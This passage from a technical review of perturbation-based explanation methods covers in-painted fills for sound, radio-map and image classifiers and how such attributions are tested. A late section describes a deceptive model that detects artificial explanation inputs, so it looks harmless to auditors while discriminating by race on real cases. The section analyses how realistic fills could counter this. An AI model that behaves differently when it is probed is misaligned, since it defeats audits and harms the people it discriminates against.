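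These image experiments all replaced the dropped coefficients with Gaussian noise instead of using an in-painter. The noise matched the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's coefficients at each level of detail. In the examples that Kolek and colleagues show, it gave more meaningful explanations than replacing the coefficients with zeros. They avoided in-painters because a mask could then omit something either because it is unimportant or because the in-painter can reconstruct it, and they left the effect of in-painting to future work. In a comparison on 100 random ImageNet photographs, CartoonX had lower distortion than the other methods when only a few coefficients were kept, but the test used the same kind of noise as the CartoonX search. The evidence for in-painted RDE in this line of work therefore comes from the experiments with sound and radio maps.

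### Which frequencies identify an instrument

The sounds come from NSynth, a collection of single musical notes. *GANSynth*, a 2019 paper on generating such notes, describes the collection as 300,000 four-second notes from 1,000 instruments. *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders* (2017), which introduced the collection, assigns every instrument to one family.

Heiß and colleagues explained a network that classifies acoustic instruments. They described each note by its magnitudes and phases at frequencies from 20 to 8,000 Hz, on a logarithmic scale that gives each octave equal space. The upper limit is the highest frequency that 16,000 samples per second can represent.

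The in-painter used by Heiß and colleagues is the generator of a GAN, a small convolutional network with 737,266 parameters. It fills in the magnitudes and phases that a random binary mask removes. They trained it for 200 epochs and report that it did not fully converge, although they found its output satisfactory. Their evidence is one completed bass note, for which the in-painter generated plausible peaks and phases that change smoothly below 270 Hz and rapidly above 600 Hz. They don't report a measure of realism or how much completions of the same note differ. The 2021 chapter by Kolek and colleagues covers the same experiment but doesn't mention the incomplete convergence.

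The explanations were found by optimising keep probabilities, as in FIDO, with a temperature of 0.1 and $\lambda = 50$. The search took a million steps, over 3,000 times as many as FIDO takes for a photograph, although each step was much smaller.

For one guitar note, the mask kept a solid band from 30 to 60 Hz. Heiß and colleagues explain that only guitar samples have a particular slope in the spectrum at these low frequencies. For a bass note, the important band was 100 to 230 Hz.

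The lowest string of a guitar in standard tuning sounds at about 82 Hz, so if the guitar sample was an ordinary note, the slope may come from the recording rather than the strings. It would then be like the snow that identifies polar bears in Dabkowski and Gal's example. Heiß and colleagues don't consider this. One could test it by filtering out everything below 60 Hz and checking whether the network still recognises guitars.

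The masks also kept many frequencies where the magnitude was close to zero. Heiß and colleagues conclude that the network relies partly on the absence of certain frequencies. Filling with silence could not have revealed this, because replacing a magnitude of zero with zero changes nothing, so the search would have dropped those frequencies to lower the penalty. Both an in-painter and random noise can put sound at those frequencies.

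The mask also kept fewer phases where the phase changes smoothly with frequency than where it changes rapidly. Heiß and colleagues suggest that the classifier needs fewer values to recognise a smooth change. Another possible explanation is that the in-painter can continue a smooth change more easily, so the search could drop most of those phases even if the classifier used them all.

Heiß and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with noise fills, so it is unclear which of these results depend on the in-painter. They also did not test the method on a classifier whose relevant frequencies they already knew, such as one trained on notes with an added tone that identifies the instrument. The two masks they show are therefore examples of what the method can produce, but little evidence of its accuracy.

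More recent work on sound has tested explanations on a larger scale. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) runs three audio classifiers on 1,100 clips from 22 classes under each of its fill conditions. Two of the classifiers differ only in whether their training included SpecAugment, a method that blanks out random parts of the input, so comparing them can separate the effect of the fill from the effect of training on incomplete inputs. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) looks for the parts of a music recording that cause its classification and reports how often they pass a test of sufficiency. For one network, the success rate was 100% for classical music and reggae but 32% for disco. Neither an average over all genres nor a test on two hand-picked notes would show such a difference.

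More recent work in-paints sound with AudioLDM, which generates audio from a text prompt. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) fills gaps of 10%, 30% or 50% in ten-second music clips with either silence or AudioLDM's output. For the shortest gap in one piano recording, four of the five prompts are for more piano and the fifth is for a change to solo clarinet. Both continuations are possible, but they could have very different effects on an instrument classifier. The distortion would then depend on how often a clarinet appears in the prompts.

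### Magnitude or phase

Heiß and colleagues also used the two-entry mask, in which one entry keeps or replaces the whole magnitude spectrum and the other does the same for the phase spectrum. They optimised one pair of keep probabilities for each instrument family over 200,000 steps with $\lambda = 30$, averaging the loss over all notes in the family.

| Instrument | Keep probability for magnitude | Keep probability for phase |
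|---|---|---|
| guitar | 0.0 | 0.999 |
| keyboard | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| flute | 0.092 | 1.0 |
| reed | 0.136 | 1.0 |
| organ | 0.829 | 1.0 |
| brass | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| bass, vocal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| string | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| mallet | 0.005 | 0.217 |

They conclude that the network classifies most instruments largely by phase. Phase alone was enough for guitars, keyboards, flutes and reeds. Strings needed only magnitude, while organ, brass, bass and vocal notes needed both, or nearly both.

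The keep probabilities are closer to yes-or-no answers than to degrees of importance, so a value of 0.829 doesn't mean that magnitude is 83% important for an organ. If every mask is binary, the average loss changes linearly as one keep probability varies and the other stays fixed, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, except in a tie. Values such as 0.829 probably arise because the search had not finished or because the slightly soft masks shifted the minimum.

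The penalty causes the mallet's low values. In the loss as written, with $\lambda = 30$, keeping the phase lowers the loss only if it reduces the distortion by more than 30. Suppose in-painting the whole note lowers the raw score for "mallet" from 9 to 3, and another instrument has a score of 5. The prediction is now wrong, but the distortion is only $\frac12 \cdot 6^2 = 18$, so the search keeps nothing. With $\lambda = 10$, it would keep the phase if that restored the score.

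A low value in the table can therefore occur even when the prediction has changed. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ has to be adjusted for each case when distortion is measured on raw scores, but they used the same $\lambda$ for all ten instruments, which makes comparisons between rows unreliable. Measuring distortion on probabilities would at least put the instruments on a common scale.

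For a single guitar note, the mask kept a low-frequency band because of the slope of its spectrum, yet here the entire magnitude spectrum of guitars is dispensable. Both results can be true, despite the apparent conflict, because a prediction can have several sufficient sets. When every original phase is available, the network's prediction may not depend on the slope, or the in-painter may be able to reconstruct it.

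The importance of phase may partly reflect the in-painter's weaknesses. If the in-painter is worse at generating phases than magnitudes, a note with in-painted phases will sound less realistic and get a more distorted score, so the search will keep the phases. Measuring separately how well the in-painter restores each spectrum would help rule this out.

If the network does rely on phase, the dataset may be the reason. *GANSynth* (2019) describes the NSynth notes as aligned. Delaying a note changes all its phases. For example, a delay of half a millisecond shifts a 1,000 Hz tone by half a cycle, although a listener would hear the same note. A network trained only on aligned notes could learn phase patterns that disappear when a note starts slightly late. Many audio classifiers, including the three in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, can't have this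 problem because they discard phase before classification.

### Missing buildings on a radio map

A radio map shows how strongly a transmitter's signal arrives at each point in an area. In a city, buildings block and reflect the signal, so it is strong along some streets and weak in the shadows of buildings. In *RadioUNet*, Levie, Yapar and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict such maps. Their networks take a hundredth of a second or less, compared with about a second for a fast physical simulation and 100 seconds for a detailed one.

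The training data, RadioMapSeer, contains 700 maps from six cities, including Berlin and London. Each covers 256 by 256 metres and has 80 transmitter positions, which gives 56,000 simulated radio maps. (In a later description of the data, Yapar, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset of Pathloss and ToA Radio Maps With Localization Application*, count 701 maps.)

City maps can be out of date, so one version of the network also receives between 1 and 300 measurements of the actual signal. Levie and colleagues tested it on maps with up to four buildings removed. On a scale where the strongest signal is 1, the typical error with a complete city map was 0.020 without measurements and 0.016 with them. With four buildings missing, the measurements reduced the error much more, from 0.074 to 0.042. The network can fill in a missing building in roughly the right place.

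Heiß and colleagues wanted to know whether the network infers the missing building from the measurements or from the pattern of the other buildings. Their mask has one entry for each building and one for each measurement, while the transmitter's position always stays in the input. They searched for the mask with matching pursuit, which adds one component at a time. They measured distortion as the squared difference between two output maps within a small box around the area of interest.

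An unchosen building disappears from the city map. To fill in unchosen measurements, Heiß and colleagues used a second network as the in-painter, which they trained on complete city maps. It receives only a city map and the transmitter's position. For each mask, it predicts a radio map from the buildings the mask keeps, and this prediction supplies the values of the unchosen measurements. They preferred this network to a GAN because radio data is expensive to collect and highly structured, and good physical simulations are available.

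One can also leave unchosen measurements out entirely by setting them to zero, the value that the network receives wherever there is no measurement. Heiß and colleagues treat full in-painting and full removal as two extremes, with a range of mixtures in between:

| Unchosen measurements | Question | Measurements the search kept |
|---|---|---|
| all in-painted | What makes this area dark? | those in the shadow of the missing building |
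| 2.5% in-painted, the rest left out | What produces both the shadow and the bright area? | those in the shadow and those just in front of the building |
| all left out | What makes this area bright? | no example given |

When nothing has been kept, there are no buildings to block the signal, so the in-painter predicts a strong signal everywhere. If the search drops a measurement in the shadow of the missing building, the in-painter replaces a dark value with a bright one. This conflicts with the shadow in the original output and raises the distortion, so the search keeps the measurement. Dropping a measurement in front of the building adds little distortion, because its value was already bright and the in-painter supplies a similar one.

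With only 2.5% in-painted, the in-painter no longer reliably supplies these bright values. Out of 300 measurements, it would fill in seven or eight at the start, and the rest would be missing. The bright measurements in front of the building then become useful because they show where the building must end. Heiß and colleagues conclude that the network used them to avoid predicting too large a building. The network, the city and the original prediction are the same in both cases, so the explanations differ only because of the fill.

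The dark measurements are plausible evidence of a missing building, because the city map shows nothing between them and the transmitter that would weaken the signal. The smaller error with measurements also shows that they help in such cases. But these explanations concern only one box on one map. Heiß and colleagues did not compare them with noise fills, and they had no independent way to know which inputs the network had used. A network trained without building data would have provided a simple check, because a correct explanation of its output could contain only measurements.

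The filled inputs are also less realistic than the use of an in-painter suggests. The second network doesn't receive the kept measurements, so it may surround a dark measurement with bright values that no real city would produce. RadioMapSeer maps are missing at most four buildings, whereas matching pursuit starts with an empty city. Leaving out measurements is probably less of a problem, since the network was trained on some inputs with very few of them.

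The kept buildings are harder to interpret than the measurements. They are spread across the map, which Heiß and colleagues attribute to the network's use of information from the whole city. However, when measurements are in-painted, a building appears on the city map and also darkens the in-painter's prediction behind it, which changes the filled measurements there. The search may therefore keep a building because it improves the fill, even if the explained network makes little direct use of it.

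A better in-painter would use both buildings and measurements to generate several possible radio maps. Diffusion models for radio maps now exist, including *RadioTrace* (2026), which uses 500 of the RadioMapSeer city maps for training and the other 200 for testing.

### Training a network to rely on measurements

An explanation can also show that a network uses the wrong evidence, and one can then try to change this by retraining. For a missing building in the transmitter's line of sight, Kolek and colleagues want the network to rely on measurements in the building's shadow rather than on patterns in the city. They call their approach interpretation-driven training. It adds the following penalty to the training loss for every such input:

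$$\ell_{\text{int}}(\Phi, x) = \big\|\Phi_J(x) - \Phi_J(\tilde{x})\big\|_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the set of pixels that the missing building occupies, $\Phi_J$ is the network's output at those pixels, and $\tilde{x}$ is the input with all buildings removed and all measurements kept. The penalty is zero if removing the other buildings doesn't change the prediction at the site of the missing one.

This is the distortion of one mask, which keeps every measurement and no buildings. The penalty thus trains the network to make the measurements a sufficient set for this part of its output. It requires only one more run of the network for each affected input, without a mask search or an in-painter. It also adds cities without buildings to the training, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs for the retrained network.

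The penalty doesn't require the prediction to be correct. A network that missed the building both with and without the rest of the city map would have a penalty of zero, and only the ordinary training loss would correct it. Kolek and colleagues compare the predictions and explanations of the original and retrained networks on one map, but they report no error rates for the retrained network. More measurements in its explanations would be weak evidence of better predictions, because the training directly rewarded that change.

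## Tests of whether in-painted attributions are more reliable

Heiß and colleagues had no known answers to check their explanations of sounds and radio maps against. Researchers have run larger tests of in-painted attributions on photographs, digits and text, but they define a reliable explanation differently. It can mean a map with few artefacts, one that agrees with a box a person drew around the object, one that stays the same when an arbitrary setting changes, or one that a model designed to deceive can't control. Faithfulness matters most for RDE. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it as reporting what the model does, as opposed to what a person would do with the same input.

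These properties can conflict. If a classifier recognises geese by the ponds they swim in, a faithful map would mark the water, so it would miss the box around the goose and look full of artefacts.

### Boxes and crops

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set to explain a ResNet classifier. They turned each map into a rectangle by drawing the smallest box around all pixels with a keep probability above 0.5. They then scored the rectangle in two ways.

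The localisation test compares the rectangle with a human-drawn box. It divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, and counts the map as correct if the result is above 0.5. If a goose fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the map marks only its head, in a square of 40 by 40, the result is 0.16, which counts as an error.

The Saliency Metric, which comes from Dabkowski and Gal, needs no human-drawn box. It crops the image to the rectangle, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it. If $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the correct label for the crop, the score is

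$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p.$$

Lower scores are better. A crop that covers a fifth of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22.

| Source of the rectangle | Localisation error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
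| FIDO, autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| centred box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| human-drawn box | 0% | 0.392 |

(Grad-CAM is a widely used method that computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer of a network.)

The GAN gave FIDO its best result on the Saliency Metric and its worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO marks only the few pixels needed to preserve the classifier's score, so they don't expect its maps to match human-drawn boxes, which are typically large. This is reasonable for any method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of pixels, since a goose's head may be enough for the classifier to recognise the goose.

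The choice of threshold probably explains part of the error too. Chang and colleagues tuned the threshold for Grad-CAM on separate images but fixed it at 0.5 for FIDO. Agarwal and Nguyen later tuned it for FIDO too, and measured an error of 27.9%, compared with 39.7% for the whole image. FIDO beat the whole image by 11.8 percentage points in their test, but by only 2.7 in the original one. The error rates aren't comparable between the two tests, because Agarwal and Nguyen used 2,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

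On the Saliency Metric, the GAN has a large lead of 0.857 over mean colour, which means that its ratio of area to probability was typically 2.4 times lower. However, its lead over Dabkowski and Gal's method, which doesn't use an in-painter, corresponds to a ratio only about 10% lower. Local averaging provides a third of the improvement from mean colour to the GAN, although it produces smears of colour rather than realistic content. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding a sharp contrast between the fill and its surroundings.

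The metric is also a poor test of faithfulness. A centred box drawn without using the picture or the classifier scores 0.414, better than FIDO with any fill except the GAN. Because the crop contains every original pixel inside the rectangle, the metric doesn't test whether the marked pixels are sufficient on their own. A single stray pixel can also stretch the rectangle. If it grows from 10% of the image, enough to hold the marked head of a goose, to 60%, the score worsens by 1.79 unless the larger crop raises the probability. The GAN's good score is therefore evidence of compact maps with few stray pixels.

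To measure artefacts more directly, Chang and colleagues computed what share of the marked area fell outside the human-drawn box on 1,971 images. The GAN had the lowest share. But this measure treats all use of the background as an error. In one of their examples, FIDO marks the net around a tench (a fish), and they consider the net relevant context that Dabkowski and Gal's method missed.

### In-painting without binary masks

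FIDO with a GAN differs from Fong and Vedaldi's method in both its search over binary masks and its fill. Chang and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes using 1,000 images. The table gives the best Saliency Metric for each combination.

| Mask | Blur or random colours | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| soft (Fong and Vedaldi) | 0.912 | 0.535 |
| binary, with keep probabilities (FIDO) | 0.763 | −0.092 |

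Neither the GAN nor binary masks are enough alone. The GAN lowers the score by 0.377 with soft masks and by 0.855 with binary ones, which fits the earlier point that an in-painter needs the exact locations of the missing pixels. The comparison is biased toward soft masks, since 0.535 is their best score from eight rounding thresholds tried on the same images. With a threshold of 0.1, the score was 1.426, worse than with no in-painter.

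The ranking is again different for localisation. FIDO's error was 48.7% with blur and 52.1% with the GAN. The soft masks with the best Saliency Metric score had an error of 79.1%.

### Adding an in-painter to three existing methods

Agarwal and Nguyen added DeepFill, the GAN that FIDO uses, to three attribution methods. One slides a 29×29-pixel grey patch across the image and records how far the label's probability drops at each position. The other two are LIME and the deletion search of Fong and Vedaldi. The tests used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a scene dataset, with a separate classifier and in-painter for each dataset.

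They first added the in-painter to the deletion search, but its maps did not become more accurate. They suspected that the search's penalties on the mask's size and roughness were hiding the effect of the fill, so they designed a simpler search, MP2. It starts with the complete image and removes the two most influential cells of a 28-by-28 grid at each step, until the label's probability falls to chance. They then ran MP2 with blur and with the in-painter.

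The tests measured the maps' localisation and their score on the deletion metric, which greys out pixels from most to least important and averages the label's probability as they are removed. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a lower deletion score is better. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with the original fill to the result with the in-painter.

| Method | Localisation error | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 |
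|---|---|---|---|
| sliding patch | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.1996 → 0.1769 | 0.2560 → 0.1944 |
| LIME | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.1355 → 0.1171 | 0.1919 → 0.1582 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.1530 → 0.1311 | 0.1980 → 0.1871 |
| whole image (localisation) or random map (deletion) | 39.7% | 0.2083 | 0.2151 |

Every score improved, but some only slightly. MP2's localisation improved by 0.37 points, or about seven images out of 2,000. Fong and Vedaldi's original search had an error of 29.35%, so the redesigned search accounts for nearly all of in-painted MP2's improvement over it. The sliding patch gained more, but it had done poorly with grey, locating objects less accurately than the whole image does and getting a worse deletion score on Places365 than a random map.

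The deletion gains are larger, at 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 5% to 24% on Places365. Agarwal and Nguyen describe in-painted MP2 as the best method on this test, but in their results in-painted LIME had lower scores, which are better, on both datasets. On the Saliency Metric, the in-painter helped the sliding patch and MP2 but made no real difference to LIME. They suggest this is because LIME ranks whole regions, and the most important regions are often the same with either fill.

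FIDO with the GAN did worse than in-painted MP2 on all three tests. Agarwal and Nguyen blame the preservation objective. They took 50 photographs of birds and had DeepFill replace either the bird or the background. The images looked realistic when DeepFill replaced the bird, but when it replaced the background, it filled the space with feathers and beaks. This criticism also applies to RDE, which keeps the evidence and fills in everything else.

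However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because FIDO and MP2 also search differently. The deletion metric favours a deletion search. If a picture shows several seals, a smallest sufficient set may contain only part of one seal's face. Greying out that part leaves the other seals visible, so the label's probability stays high even if the explanation is correct.

### Stability

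Running LIME twice on the same image gives different maps because LIME covers different random regions each time. Agarwal and Nguyen ran it five times on each of 1,000 images, with 500 samples per run, and compared the resulting maps. They varied the patch size for the sliding-patch method and the mask size for MP2.

The in-painter made LIME considerably more stable. The average rank correlation between two maps of the same ImageNet photograph rose from 0.155 to 0.379 with 150 regions per image, and from 0.573 to 0.667 with 50. For MP2, rank correlation rose from 0.522 to 0.698, but another measure, which compares the local structure of the maps, barely changed (0.476 to 0.479). For the sliding patch, structural similarity rose from 0.698 to 0.781, while rank correlation fell from 0.404 to 0.317, although both correlations varied widely between images.

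The cause in LIME's case appears to be the missingness bias described earlier. The classifier gave about a fifth of the grey samples one of three labels ("jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom). The original label often had a probability near zero whichever regions were grey, so LIME had little to fit except noise. The labels for in-painted samples were spread almost evenly, and in one picture of a dog the original label's probability fell only when an eye was missing.

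In-painting helps the sliding patch in a similar way. When a patch of 53 by 53 pixels lay entirely outside the object's box, filling it with grey changed the label's probability by 0.09 on average, while in-painting it changed the probability by 0.04. The in-painted map therefore has less of a halo around the object. Part of the remaining 0.04 may be a real effect of the background.

In-painting improved LIME's stability most for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while filling with grey was often better for birds and medium-sized objects. There, the label's probability stayed high in the in-painted samples, so LIME again had little variation to fit.

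A method can also easily be stable without being accurate. For example, one that marked the centre of every image would produce identical maps on every run. LIME's improvement in stability is more meaningful because Agarwal and Nguyen found a plausible cause for it and the deletion scores improved as well.

### What in-painted maps may leave out

A small, tidy map can also be incomplete. Dropping every pixel that the in-painter predicts well removes many artefacts, but it can also remove pixels that the classifier uses. Popescu and colleagues argue that in-painters over-regularise explanations in this way, and they proposed knockoffs to reduce the omissions.

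They tested this on 2,966 MNIST digits with three fills: the black background, an autoencoder that in-paints, and knockoffs. The autoencoder's maps contained only a few pixels, often at curves or the ends of strokes, while the knockoff maps covered more of the strokes and also some empty areas where a stroke would turn the digit into another one. For the preservation search, the Saliency Metric gave these results (lower is better):

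| Threshold for marking a pixel | Black | Autoencoder | Knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.266 | −0.440 | −0.418 |
| 0.5 | −0.228 | −0.334 | −0.391 |
| 0.6 | −0.154 | −0.167 | −0.363 |

The knockoffs' average lead comes from a few digits. At a threshold of 0.4 they did best on 0, 3 and 8, while the autoencoder did best on 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Popescu and colleagues explain that the knockoff of a 0, 3 or 8 is usually another of these three, so the strokes that differ lie inside the original digit and the rectangle stays small. Knockoffs of other digits often differ from the original further out. The result therefore depends as much on the digits' shapes as on the quality of the explanation. In a separate test with only 5s and 6s, the knockoff maps were sometimes much noisier than the autoencoder's.

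Popescu and colleagues conclude that in-painting causes omissions. Their maps are consistent with this, but they had no independent record of which pixels the classifier used, so they couldn't show that a missing pixel was an error. The Saliency Metric can't show this either, because it gives better scores to small rectangles. They acknowledge in their conclusion that compactness may be the wrong thing to measure.

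### When the test uses the same fill

The pixel-removal test by Chang and colleagues has a more serious problem. They took 1,533 correctly classified photographs, replaced pixels in order of importance, and counted how many replacements it took to lower the log-odds of the label by a given amount. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest pixels, but the test used the same GAN to fill in the removed pixels, so FIDO's search had already been optimized on the kind of fills used to score it.

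Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the GAN version. They point out that FIDO with local averaging or the autoencoder, neither of which used the GAN, also beat FIDO with mean colour, blur or random colours in the same test. A good score therefore doesn't require an exact match between search and test. But the test may still favour the GAN, local averaging and the autoencoder, because all three continue the colours of the kept pixels, as the test itself does.

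*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) shows how strong the effect can be in text. It re-examines input marginalisation, which measures a word's importance by replacing it with alternatives from BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words. This is in-painting for sentences. The paper compares it with deleting the word. Each method ranks the words by importance, and the test removes words in that order and tracks the classifier's confidence in its label. Lower confidence indicates a better ranking.

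| Dataset | Test removes words by | BERT fills | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | deleting them | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| film reviews | replacing them using BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| pairs of sentences | deleting them | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| pairs of sentences | replacing them using BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

Each method performs best when the test removes words the same way the method does. The earlier work that introduced input marginalisation tested it with BERT replacements and concluded that it was superior.

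Pham and colleagues also ran tests that avoid this match. In ROAR (remove and retrain), they removed the top-ranked words from every training and test example, trained new classifiers on the remaining words, and measured the loss of accuracy. When they removed 10% of the words, accuracy fell to 74.59% with the ranking from simple deletion and 76.22% with the ranking from BERT fills, a small but statistically significant advantage for deletion. No other difference in these retraining tests was significant. Deletion also agreed better with the words that people had marked as important. They found no evidence that realistic fills improved this method.

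One reason is that some words are easy to guess. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is nearly always "hot" again and the word gets almost no importance. Its attribution stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the weights in the classifier's last layer. For such a word, the attribution reflects the language model more than the classifier.

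Another reason is that a sentence with one word missing is hardly unusual. LIME removes half of the words on average, and filling them in with BERT consistently improved LIME in tests with retraining, though not in agreement with human annotations. An RDE search is closer to LIME because it usually replaces far more of the input than a single word, but this also leaves the in-painter less context.

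Realistic text also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of editing a text to change a classifier's output. Large language models wrote the most natural edits, but these often failed to change the output.

For images, Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion test is the best available answer to the charge of circularity. The test removes pixels by greying them out, as the original sliding-patch and LIME methods do, so it should favour those methods, but the in-painted versions scored better. Their advantage can't come from using the same fill as the test. However, grey pixels also disturb the classifier, so part of each drop in probability may come from that disturbance rather than from the loss of evidence.

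*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a method that doesn't depend on in-painting. A corrected version of RISE, which covers an image with random masks, improved on the original by about 14% for a ResNet-50 under the ordinary deletion test and by 25% under the paper's own variant. An evaluation designed on the same principles as a method can therefore exaggerate the method's improvement, even when part of that improvement is real.

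### Choosing a fill for the test

Even if a test should not use the same fill as the search, it must use some fill, and the choice can reverse the result. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared fills from a random training image with fills from a diffusion model. The paper ranked three methods: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a plain gradient map, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

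| Fill in the test | Ranking when important regions go first | Ranking when unimportant regions go first |
|---|---|---|
| random training image | integrated gradients, LRP, gradient map | LRP, gradient map, integrated gradients |
| diffusion model | LRP, gradient map, integrated gradients | integrated gradients, LRP, gradient map |

Changing the fill moves integrated gradients from first place to last, or from last to first. Nothing about the explanations has changed.

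Blücher and colleagues also propose a score for how well a classifier handles a fill. They remove random regions and record how much probability the original label keeps. In their experiments, the choice of fill changed this score more (0.188) than the number of regions (0.074), the choice of model (0.055) or the shape of the regions (0.037). A filled image can score well without looking realistic to a person. A standard ResNet-50 performed poorly with patches of flat colour, but one trained with a more elaborate procedure recognised pictures with high confidence even when such patches covered much of the image. In-painting may therefore help classifiers trained with modern methods less than it helped those in the older studies.

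A high score can also result from the in-painter restoring the missing object. Blücher and colleagues remove regions in both orders, most important first and least important first, and use the area between the two curves instead of trying to settle on one correct fill. If a fill lowers both curves equally, the effect cancels. This gave consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill and other settings.

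Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region also strongly affects test results, because it reveals information about the label. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), hides this shape and avoids retraining. It fills each gap by interpolating between neighbouring pixels and adding noise, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains. This simple kind of in-painting works only for images.

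ROAD is poorly suited to rate-distortion explanations, however. Qin and colleagues point out that its fill isn't applicable when a method selects very few features, as RDE is designed to do. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that smoothing a finished map improved its ROAD score in most comparisons, even though smoothing adds no information about the model. In-painted maps tend to be compact and smooth, so they could score higher on ROAD without being more faithful.

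A conditional fill doesn't protect a test from adversarial patterns either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels with a simple in-painting algorithm. The score initially fell fastest for integrated gradients but then stagnated. The review links this to adversarial examples, which the other methods avoided. Replacing a few pixels can apparently disrupt a classifier even when the fill leaves no visible trace.

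### A diffusion model as the test

The repainting test by Cohen and colleagues, which uses Stable Diffusion, succeeds only if the prediction changes to the classifier's second-ranked label. If the prediction for a picture of a goose changes to "jigsaw puzzle", this counts as a failure, though it would count as a success in an ordinary deletion test.

They measured how far each test separates real attribution methods from random maps, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. For ResNet-50, the gap was 0.49 with the diffusion model, 0.43 with blur, 0.26 with deletion and 0.22 with mean colour. For a version of AlexNet that tells cats from dogs, the gap was 0.69 with the diffusion model and at most 0.32 with the others. For a vision transformer, blur did slightly better than the diffusion model (0.59 against 0.57), which again suggests that the need for realistic fills depends on the classifier.

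The rankings also changed. On convolutional networks, all three conventional tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while the diffusion test ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps do well in conventional tests because they disturb the classifier so much. Scattered maps are also the hardest for Stable Diffusion to repaint, even after the test groups pixels into patches, so the in-painter may cause some of SmoothGrad's poor result.

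Part of the gap between real and random maps may come from the scoring formula. When the label changes as intended, Cohen and colleagues run the attribution method again on the repainted image for the new label. They multiply the score by the share of the new map's top pixels that lie in the repainted area or in the method's earlier map for that label. A method that always marks the centre keeps its full score. If the random baseline draws a new map each time and the test repaints 10% of the image, only about 19% of the new map's top pixels will qualify by chance. Random maps would then lose most of their score even if repainting the areas they mark changed the label as often as it does for real maps.

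Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between two maps in cases where the tests disagreed about which method was best. They report that the 656 responses overwhelmingly favoured the diffusion test's choice. This is good evidence that the favoured maps look convincing, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because people can't see what the classifier used and will tend to prefer a map that highlights the goose to one that highlights the pond.

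The test covers existing attribution methods but no in-painted ones. Applying it to FIDO or in-painted RDE would reintroduce the problem of matching fills, unless the search used a very different in-painter from the test's.

### Models built to deceive

None of these image studies tests a model built to deceive the explanation method. The attack on LIME and SHAP described earlier works because the model can distinguish filled inputs from real ones, so better fills should make the attack harder. Suppose a model discriminates by race except when a detector flags the input as artificial. If the detector flags 95% of noise-filled inputs but only 1% of real ones, the model discriminates in 99% of real cases but looks harmless in 95% of the explanation method's queries. If filled inputs had the same distribution as real ones, the detector would flag both at the same rate, and a model that looked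 harmless in 95% of queries would also behave harmlessly in 95% of real cases.

Actual in-painters fall short of this. An attacker who knows which in-painter the explanation method uses can train a detector on its output, and the detector may pick up seams or textures that people don't notice. An auditor could make this harder by choosing the in-painter only after receiving the model. How much protection this gives would have to be tested separately, since localisation and stability scores don't measure it.

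### Recent practice and known answers

Newer attribution papers usually report several tests and rarely rely on a generative in-painter. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) combines deletion tests with ROAD, retraining and human-drawn boxes. Using several tests makes the results less dependent on any one fill, but a map can pass all of them by being compact and centred on the object.

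*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists three choices that affect such tests: the size of the regions, the fill, and whether the score refers to the predicted or the true label. It defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all and only the regions that substantially influence the output. A rate-distortion explanation can't meet this definition when the evidence is redundant, because the smallest sufficient set leaves out the second seal by design. A fair test of RDE would check whether the kept part is sufficient and whether a smaller part would also be sufficient.

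Retraining is the usual way to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't answer this question for an existing classifier because it tests a new one. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace the whole difficulty to the lack of ground-truth explanations. Without them, researchers can judge an explanation only indirectly, by changing the input and watching the output.

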